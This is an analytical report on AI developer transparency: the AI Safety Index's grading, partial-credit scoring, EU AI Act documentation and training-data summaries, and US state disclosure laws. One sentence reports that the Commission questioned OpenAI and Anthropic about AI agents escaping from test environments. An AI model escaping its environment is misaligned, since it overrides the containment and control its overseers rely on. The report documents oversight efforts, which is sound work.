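The overall letter grades are less informative than the scores because the institute rounds down. Anthropic scored 2.66 and needed 2.7 for a B−. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though the report's text lists it as a C+ and the scorecard lists it as a C. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would move up one grade, and its finding that no company scored above a C+ would no longer hold.

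A single reviewer can also move a company across a grade cutoff. If one of three reviewers in a domain raised Anthropic's grade by a full letter, the domain score would rise by a third of a point and the overall score by about 0.06, enough for a B−. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell a unanimous C from an even split between B and D.

### What counts as information sharing

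Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grades for information sharing, although neither met any of the Index's compute indicators. DeepSeek met more of those indicators than any other company in the table but is tied for the lowest grade. The results differ mainly because the two indices cover different things, though they also scored different models about half a year apart.

The domain has ten indicators:

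- publishing system prompts
- publishing a specification of how the model should behave
- reporting under the G7's voluntary scheme for AI developers
- signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- signing the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit
- answering the institute's survey
- endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence
- reporting serious incidents to governments and others
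- speaking publicly about extreme risks
- engaging with proposed safety laws

Only the first two concern technical facts about a model. Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a behaviour specification, OpenAI publishes a specification, and xAI publishes some prompts. The other six companies publish neither.

Several of the remaining indicators measure a company's cooperation or its political position. To earn an A, a company must disclose information and also be one that "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". A developer that published its complete training recipe but lobbied against safety laws would not fit that description. The grade is a reasonable measure of how a company deals with the public and with governments, but a poor guide to how much it has disclosed about how it builds its models.

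None of the 37 indicators covers training compute or development stages. The behaviour specification comes closest to a training objective. Anthropic uses its specification, which it calls a constitution, at several stages of training and to produce synthetic data. OpenAI's specification guides the people who rate its models' answers, and OpenAI trains some models to reason about the document before they reply. These documents describe the intended result in far more detail than the one-line statements of intent that satisfy the Index, but they do not list the stages of training or the rewards used in each.

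One survey question comes closer by asking whether leading companies should report the training methods and "optimization pressures" applied to a model's written-out reasoning. In the published replies, only OpenAI and Z.ai answered this question. Both agreed that developers should be careful about such training, but neither ticked the statement about reporting it. OpenAI added that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, and that it had fixed the fault. This disclosure about a training objective is more useful than most of those that earn the point in the Index, but OpenAI gave it as background to a question about principles.

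One of the index's indicators covers support for outside safety researchers through funding, mentoring or access to models. The survey also asks companies to describe their technical safety teams and estimate how many full-time staff each has. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic and Meta named teams. The survey doesn't ask how much compute these teams receive, so it wouldn't help a reader tell whether OpenAI had kept a promise like its 20 per cent pledge.

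### Criticism of the AI Safety Index

eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The trade publication considers the index better suited to judging how companies govern themselves than to ranking products. The distinction is sensible, since only one of the six domains measures models' behaviour directly.

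One reviewer on the panel criticized even that domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", because benchmarks miss harms such as chatbots' effects on vulnerable users. The Future of Life Institute largely agrees, replying that readers should treat benchmark results as a floor. It plans to cover more of the harms that are hard to measure. The July edition had already added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

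The institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Because companies control what they disclose, it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private. On governance, some of the panel's reviewers found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The same lack of evidence could therefore count against a company or slightly in its favour, depending on the reviewer. All three companies received an F.

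Two of the ten indicators on information sharing cover the institute's own survey and its superintelligence statement. The survey is a defensible test of openness, but endorsing the statement is a weaker one, because a company can be completely open about its work and still reject a ban. Reviewers choose their own weights, so an outsider can't calculate how much either indicator affected a grade.

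The published evidence contains at least one apparent mistake. The survey asks whether a company released the same version of its model that it had tested for safety. The answer in OpenAI's column is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and matches Google DeepMind's answer word for word. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether the mistake affected the grade, whereas in a points-based index anyone could correct the entry and recalculate the total.

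### Half a point for half an answer

Partial credit departs less from yes-or-no scoring than letter grades do. Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology and telecoms companies on how they treat their users' privacy and freedom of expression, divides each indicator into narrower questions called elements. A full answer to an element scores 100, a partial answer 50 and no answer 0, and the indicator's score is the average of its element scores. Researchers leave out any element that does not apply to the company.

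That last rule would have helped BLOOMZ, which lost points in 2023 on questions that make no sense for a downloadable model. It works because an average can cover a different number of questions for each developer. But graders then have to decide which questions apply, and companies have a reason to argue that the awkward ones don't.

The European Open Source AI Index, run by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, also has three levels. It rates AI models as open, partial or closed on features such as training data, weights and documentation. The partial rating is useful because a developer can release only some of its data or code.

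Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares 16 notable releases using "yes", "partial / gated" and "no". None of them included the data recipe that, according to Mozilla, the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. (The ten points that Mozilla prints beside the comparison come from the initiative's older definition for software and do not mention training data. That requirement belongs to its separate definition for AI, from 2024.)

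Mozilla's middle category covers both releases that are incomplete and releases that are complete but require users to apply or accept conditions first. Someone who needs the complete dataset could use the second kind but not the first.

### One answer under three methods

Suppose Cedar, one of the imaginary developers introduced at the start, trained its model in four stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It reports using 340,000 H100 chip-hours but gives no FLOP figure, and it names only the first two stages. Birch publishes its training compute in FLOP but nothing about its stages. Ash publishes nothing on either subject.

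Under the Index's criteria, Cedar gets zero for compute, as Meta did, and zero for stages because its list is incomplete. Under a scheme that allowed half credit, it would get half a point for each.

A panel's result depends on its members. Suppose one reviewer thinks chip-hours on a known chip are nearly as good as a FLOP figure and gives Cedar a B. A second gives it a C+. A third cares most about what the model learned in reinforcement learning, which Cedar left out, and gives it a D. Cedar's average is 2.1. If the same reviewers give Birch a B, a C and a D, its average is 2.0.

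| Method | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Cedar's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point or none for each question | 0 | 1 | 0 | Joint last |
| Half a point for a partial answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | Joint first |
| Average of three reviewers' grades | 0 (F) | 2.0 (C) | 2.1 (C) | First, narrowly |

Cedar goes from joint last to first under the panel without disclosing anything more. But if the third reviewer gave it an F instead of a D, its average would fall to about 1.8, a C−, and Birch would overtake it.

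The half-credit result also depends on how the index divides its questions, which can affect the ranking as much as how it grades the answers. Suppose the index split its compute question into three elements, as Ranking Digital Rights might, and asked for FLOP, chip-hours and chip type. Cedar would score 67 per cent on compute, and Birch, which published only FLOP, would score 33 per cent. With its 50 per cent on stages, Cedar would average 58 per cent. Birch, with zero on stages, would average 17 per cent.

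Half credit still discards information. A developer that named three of four stages would get the same half point as one that named only one, and a vague answer such as "thousands of chips for several months" might score as high as Cedar's exact chip-hours.

### How much should depend on the grader?

Yes-or-no scoring is fairly easy to reproduce, and the Index's scorers agreed on about nine in ten decisions. Partial credit also requires graders to distinguish partial answers from inadequate ones, so they will probably agree less often.

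Partial credit can make graders disagree more often without making the totals less reliable, because each disagreement changes the total by less. Suppose two people grade 100 questions as yes or no and disagree on 10 of them. If their disagreements go in random directions, their totals will typically differ by about √10, or 3.2 points. If partial credit doubles the number of disagreements to 20 but each is worth only half a point, the typical difference falls to 0.5 × √20, or 2.2 points. It would return to 3.2 points only if the graders disagreed on 40 questions.

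The calculation assumes that the graders are equally strict. If one consistently gives partial credit for answers with little detail and the other does not, the differences add up instead of cancelling. An index that gives partial credit therefore needs a written criterion for "partial" as well as for "full", such as accepting chip-hours only if the developer also names the chip.

A panel of reviewers can notice things that no question anticipated. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios put the change in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The old pledge and the weaker one would have earned the same point on a checklist that covered only whether a company had published a safety policy.

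The best grading method therefore depends on the question. A company either discloses a FLOP figure or doesn't, so a fixed criterion loses little information, especially if the index gives half credit for chip-hours. Partial credit is more useful for a list of development stages, which can be more or less complete. Experts have to judge whether a company's plan for controlling a dangerous model is any good, and the Future of Life Institute could make their judgements easier to check by publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously.

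## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

Answering the Index is voluntary, and most of the largest developers decline to answer its questions about compute. The EU's AI Act requires developers to record much of the same information, but they must give most of it to regulators and publish little of it. California and New York require developers to publish information, mainly about how they manage catastrophic risks rather than how they built their models.

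### The EU's documentation form

Since 2 August 2025, a developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation for regulators and give part of it to companies that build products on the model. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation requirements unless the model carries systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form for the documentation. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

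The form specifies who may receive each answer. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models.

| Subject | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
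| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Training process | Main stages, techniques, design choices, and what the model is designed to optimise for | The same | Nothing |
| Design rationale | How and why the developer made its key choices | The same | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 5 to 15 billion | The same range |

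The public receives none of these answers. Signatories only have to publish contact details for requesting the documentation, although the Code encourages them to consider publishing more.

Even the AI Office gets information from the form only on request. It has to name the specific items, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Companies that build on the model should get their part of the form without asking, and if they need more information to understand the model, the developer normally has 14 days to reply.

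If the AI Office asked for everything in the first column, it would know more about most models than readers of the Index do. It could check the FLOP figure against the chip-days, whereas the Index's scorers do not require the two to agree. It could also divide chip-days by calendar days to get the average number of chips, a figure Meta left out of its answers to the Index.

The form's parameter field covers a model's total parameters, not the number that process each token, so using it to estimate training compute can give too high a figure. An official who did this for Writer's Palmyra X5 would get 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about nine times Writer's own figure, and would place the model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers also report on the form how they measured compute, and a careful answer would prevent this error.

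A developer can enter "N/A" in the energy field if a compute or hardware provider has not supplied the information needed for an estimate, but the developer should say what kind of information is missing. The Index has a similar rule for statements that information is unavailable. The similarity may not be a coincidence, since Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the Index, was vice-chair of the group that drafted this chapter.

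The form recommends about 400 words on stages and objectives, plus 200 on the reasons for key choices. In its example, the developer first trains the model to predict the next word, then trains it on human preferences to make it more useful. The example gives the number of passes over the data for each step and names the loss function for the first. It is more technical than the Index's example but includes only one step after pretraining. A developer that copied the format could report a process like DeepSeek's six stages for R1 as two and still claim to have described the "main steps or stages".

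The form omits five of the Index's compute questions: total compute including experiments, the compute provider, carbon emissions, water use, and internal compute allocation. The Code's safety chapter commits signatories to giving the people responsible for managing systemic risk enough computing resources, but it does not specify a share or require a breakdown by team.

### Signing the Code has not led to more publication on compute

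Seven of the Index's 13 developers have signed the whole Code. Together they earned 20 of a possible 63 compute points in 2025. IBM and Writer earned 18 of those points, and the other five signatories earned two of a possible 45.

A similar result appears in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector that scores the public documentation of 39 models. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 and the rest 26.3. On compute and energy, signatories scored 5.6 per cent and the others 16.7 per cent, possibly because more of the others release their weights and document their models for people who download them. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which gives results from the same benchmark, reports that 84.6 per cent of the models came with no figure for training energy.

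The Code lets signatories keep these figures private, so withholding them is not a breach. The encouragement to publish appears to have had little effect.

### What the compute thresholds do

The EU's two thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, determine which duties apply to a developer. A developer whose model reaches or will reach the higher threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being on the list would suggest that a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but the Commission can also designate models trained with less.

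National authorities could have trouble applying the threshold, because the form gives them only an order of magnitude, while the AI Office would have a more precise figure. If a developer rounds to the nearest power of ten, "10^25" could mean anything from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, and the official would not know whether the model was above or below the threshold.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

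The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

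Developers can also be fined for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. This is a major advantage over the Index, where a developer that publishes a false figure risks only damage to its reputation and perhaps the loss of a point.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th, which is probably right because his firm represents developers in dealings with the office. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance. Neither set, as Mondaq describes them, was about training compute.

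In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office was still analysing the replies. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments. The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

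### The public summary of training content

The main document that the AI Act requires developers to publish about how they built a model is a summary of its training data. This duty covers open-source models too. Developers have to follow a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025. It has three sections:

- the developer, the model and the general types of data
- the sources, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data
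- how the developer respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content

The European Commission says the summary will help copyright holders judge what kinds of content a developer used and whether it followed EU rules on text and data mining. The summary does not provide compute figures, but it covers one part of the development process. Developers must identify the AI models that generated their synthetic data, which would reveal some cases where one model was trained on another's output.

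*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a peer-reviewed conference paper, presents a way to grade these summaries. It breaks the template and the published document down into 242 small questions, called metrics, each of which tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade.

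An answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. Important questions carry more weight:

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Suppose Birch, the imaginary developer, answers two questions with weights of 3 and 1. It would score 88 per cent for a full answer to the first and a half answer to the second, and 63 per cent for the reverse. The calculation leaves out questions that do not apply but includes optional ones, so a developer that volunteers more information can score higher.

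By January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues had found four summaries, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
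| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document on Phi-4 was the only failure. It lacked whole sections, and Microsoft answered the template's question about public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to be a public summary. Microsoft may not have had to publish one yet, because Phi-4 came out in December 2024 and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

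The high scores depend partly on how simple the training data was. Apertus scored 100 per cent for transparency in six of the eight sections, but in several of those the developer only had to state that it had not used the kind of data the section covered. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about that. A developer that used every kind of source would have many more chances to lose points.

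The overall scores also do not match the method in the paper. Blankvoort and colleagues say they average the section scores, but doing this for Bielik gives 93 per cent for transparency and 83 per cent for usefulness. Judging by the other grades, Bielik would then have an A and a B+ instead of a B+ and a C+. They may have pooled all the metrics, which would give more weight to sections with more questions. Phi-4 would come last under either method.

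One person scored each summary and a second checked the result with the first, so we don't know how closely two independent graders would agree. The Index's scorers worked separately, which is a better test of agreement. Neither person could see the training data, so a high mark for "correctness" does not confirm that the developer told the truth.

### From no summaries to mediocre ones

In March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They argued that these companies were probably taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it. They noted that small teams had written good summaries, so large companies should be able to as well.

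By early December, however, the website *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group that includes two of the paper's authors, runs the site and had graded 64 of the summaries, including at least one from each of the six companies.

| Developer | Usual grade for transparency | Usual grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
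| Mistral | C | C |
| Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek (one summary) | D+ | D+ |

The large developers now publish summaries, most likely to avoid fines, although the lab's list does not show when each summary appeared. Their grades suggest that they do little more than the law requires. Small, open projects still get the best grades, led by the French company Pleias with A+ on both measures.

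The lab also gives what it calls a preliminary list of 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, four are IBM Granite models, and the list also includes Writer's Palmyra X5 and X6. IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 edition of the Index. The Granite models on the list are newer than the one the Index scored, but Palmyra X5 is the model it scored for Writer. A developer's willingness to answer the Index's questions evidently doesn't reliably predict whether it will publish the summary that EU law requires.

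### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish information such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and terms of service.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and publish their reasons if they change it. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

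New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

Neither state requires developers to publish how much compute they used for training, though both use that amount to decide which models their laws cover. If a developer publishes a report because SB 53 requires it, readers can infer that the model took more than 10^26 operations, but not how many more. The table compares the three laws with the Index's questions. "Confidential" means that the EU can request the answer but the developer does not have to publish it.

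| Question in the Index | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, final training run | Confidential | Not asked | Not asked |
| Compute including research | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Duration | Confidential | Not asked | Not asked |
| Hardware | Confidential (as chip-days) | Not asked | Not asked |
| Provider | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
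| Energy | Confidential | Not asked | Not asked |
| Carbon emissions | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Clean water | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Internal compute allocation | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Model stages | Confidential (main stages) | Not asked | Not asked |
| Model objectives | Confidential | Not asked | Not asked |

No law in the table requires a developer to publish the answer to any of these 11 questions. Even regulators have no standard question to ask about internal compute allocation, so a pledge like OpenAI's to devote 20 per cent of its compute to alignment would remain as hard to check as before.

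### Should the answers be public?

The best argument for confidential reporting is that regulators can get more detail than the public would. The EU's form collects in one place the numbers that Google feared its rivals would combine, but the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and keep the information secure. A developer can therefore give the AI Office a precise answer without helping its competitors. The same reasoning applies to security concerns, though a regulator holding these files for every large developer would be an attractive target for hackers.

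However, confidential answers are useful only if the regulator asks for and checks them. The AI Office may never request a particular developer's compute figure, in which case nobody outside the company will see it. Anyone can check published figures. For example, Writer's answers to the Index imply that its chips ran at 99 per cent of their peak speed, which outsiders can notice only because Writer published the numbers. Virkkunen's remark about the press shows that a regulator with a legal right to reports can still miss things that outsiders find.

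Publication also lets outsiders compare developers' disclosures. Because the law requires developers to publish training summaries, the AI Accountability Lab could grade 64 of them and list the ones that were missing. Nobody outside the Commission could do the same for the documentation form.

Secrecy more directly disadvantages companies that modify a model. They take on a provider's duties if they use more than a third of the original training compute, but the form does not entitle them to that figure. If they cannot find or estimate it, the Commission's guidelines set a fallback threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP for a model without systemic risk. For Birch's model, the real threshold is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22. A customer could therefore take on these duties with a sixth of the compute, only because Birch kept its total private.

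A compromise would be to publish the rounded figures that the form already contains for national authorities. Birch would then disclose training compute of 10^24 FLOP, to the nearest power of ten, and a size of 5 to 15 billion parameters. From these, a rival could estimate only that Birch used between about 3.5 trillion and 105 trillion training tokens, a range too wide to reveal much about its methods. Readers would still learn the model's rough scale, and the AI Office could add whether the model's training compute was above 10^25 FLOP.
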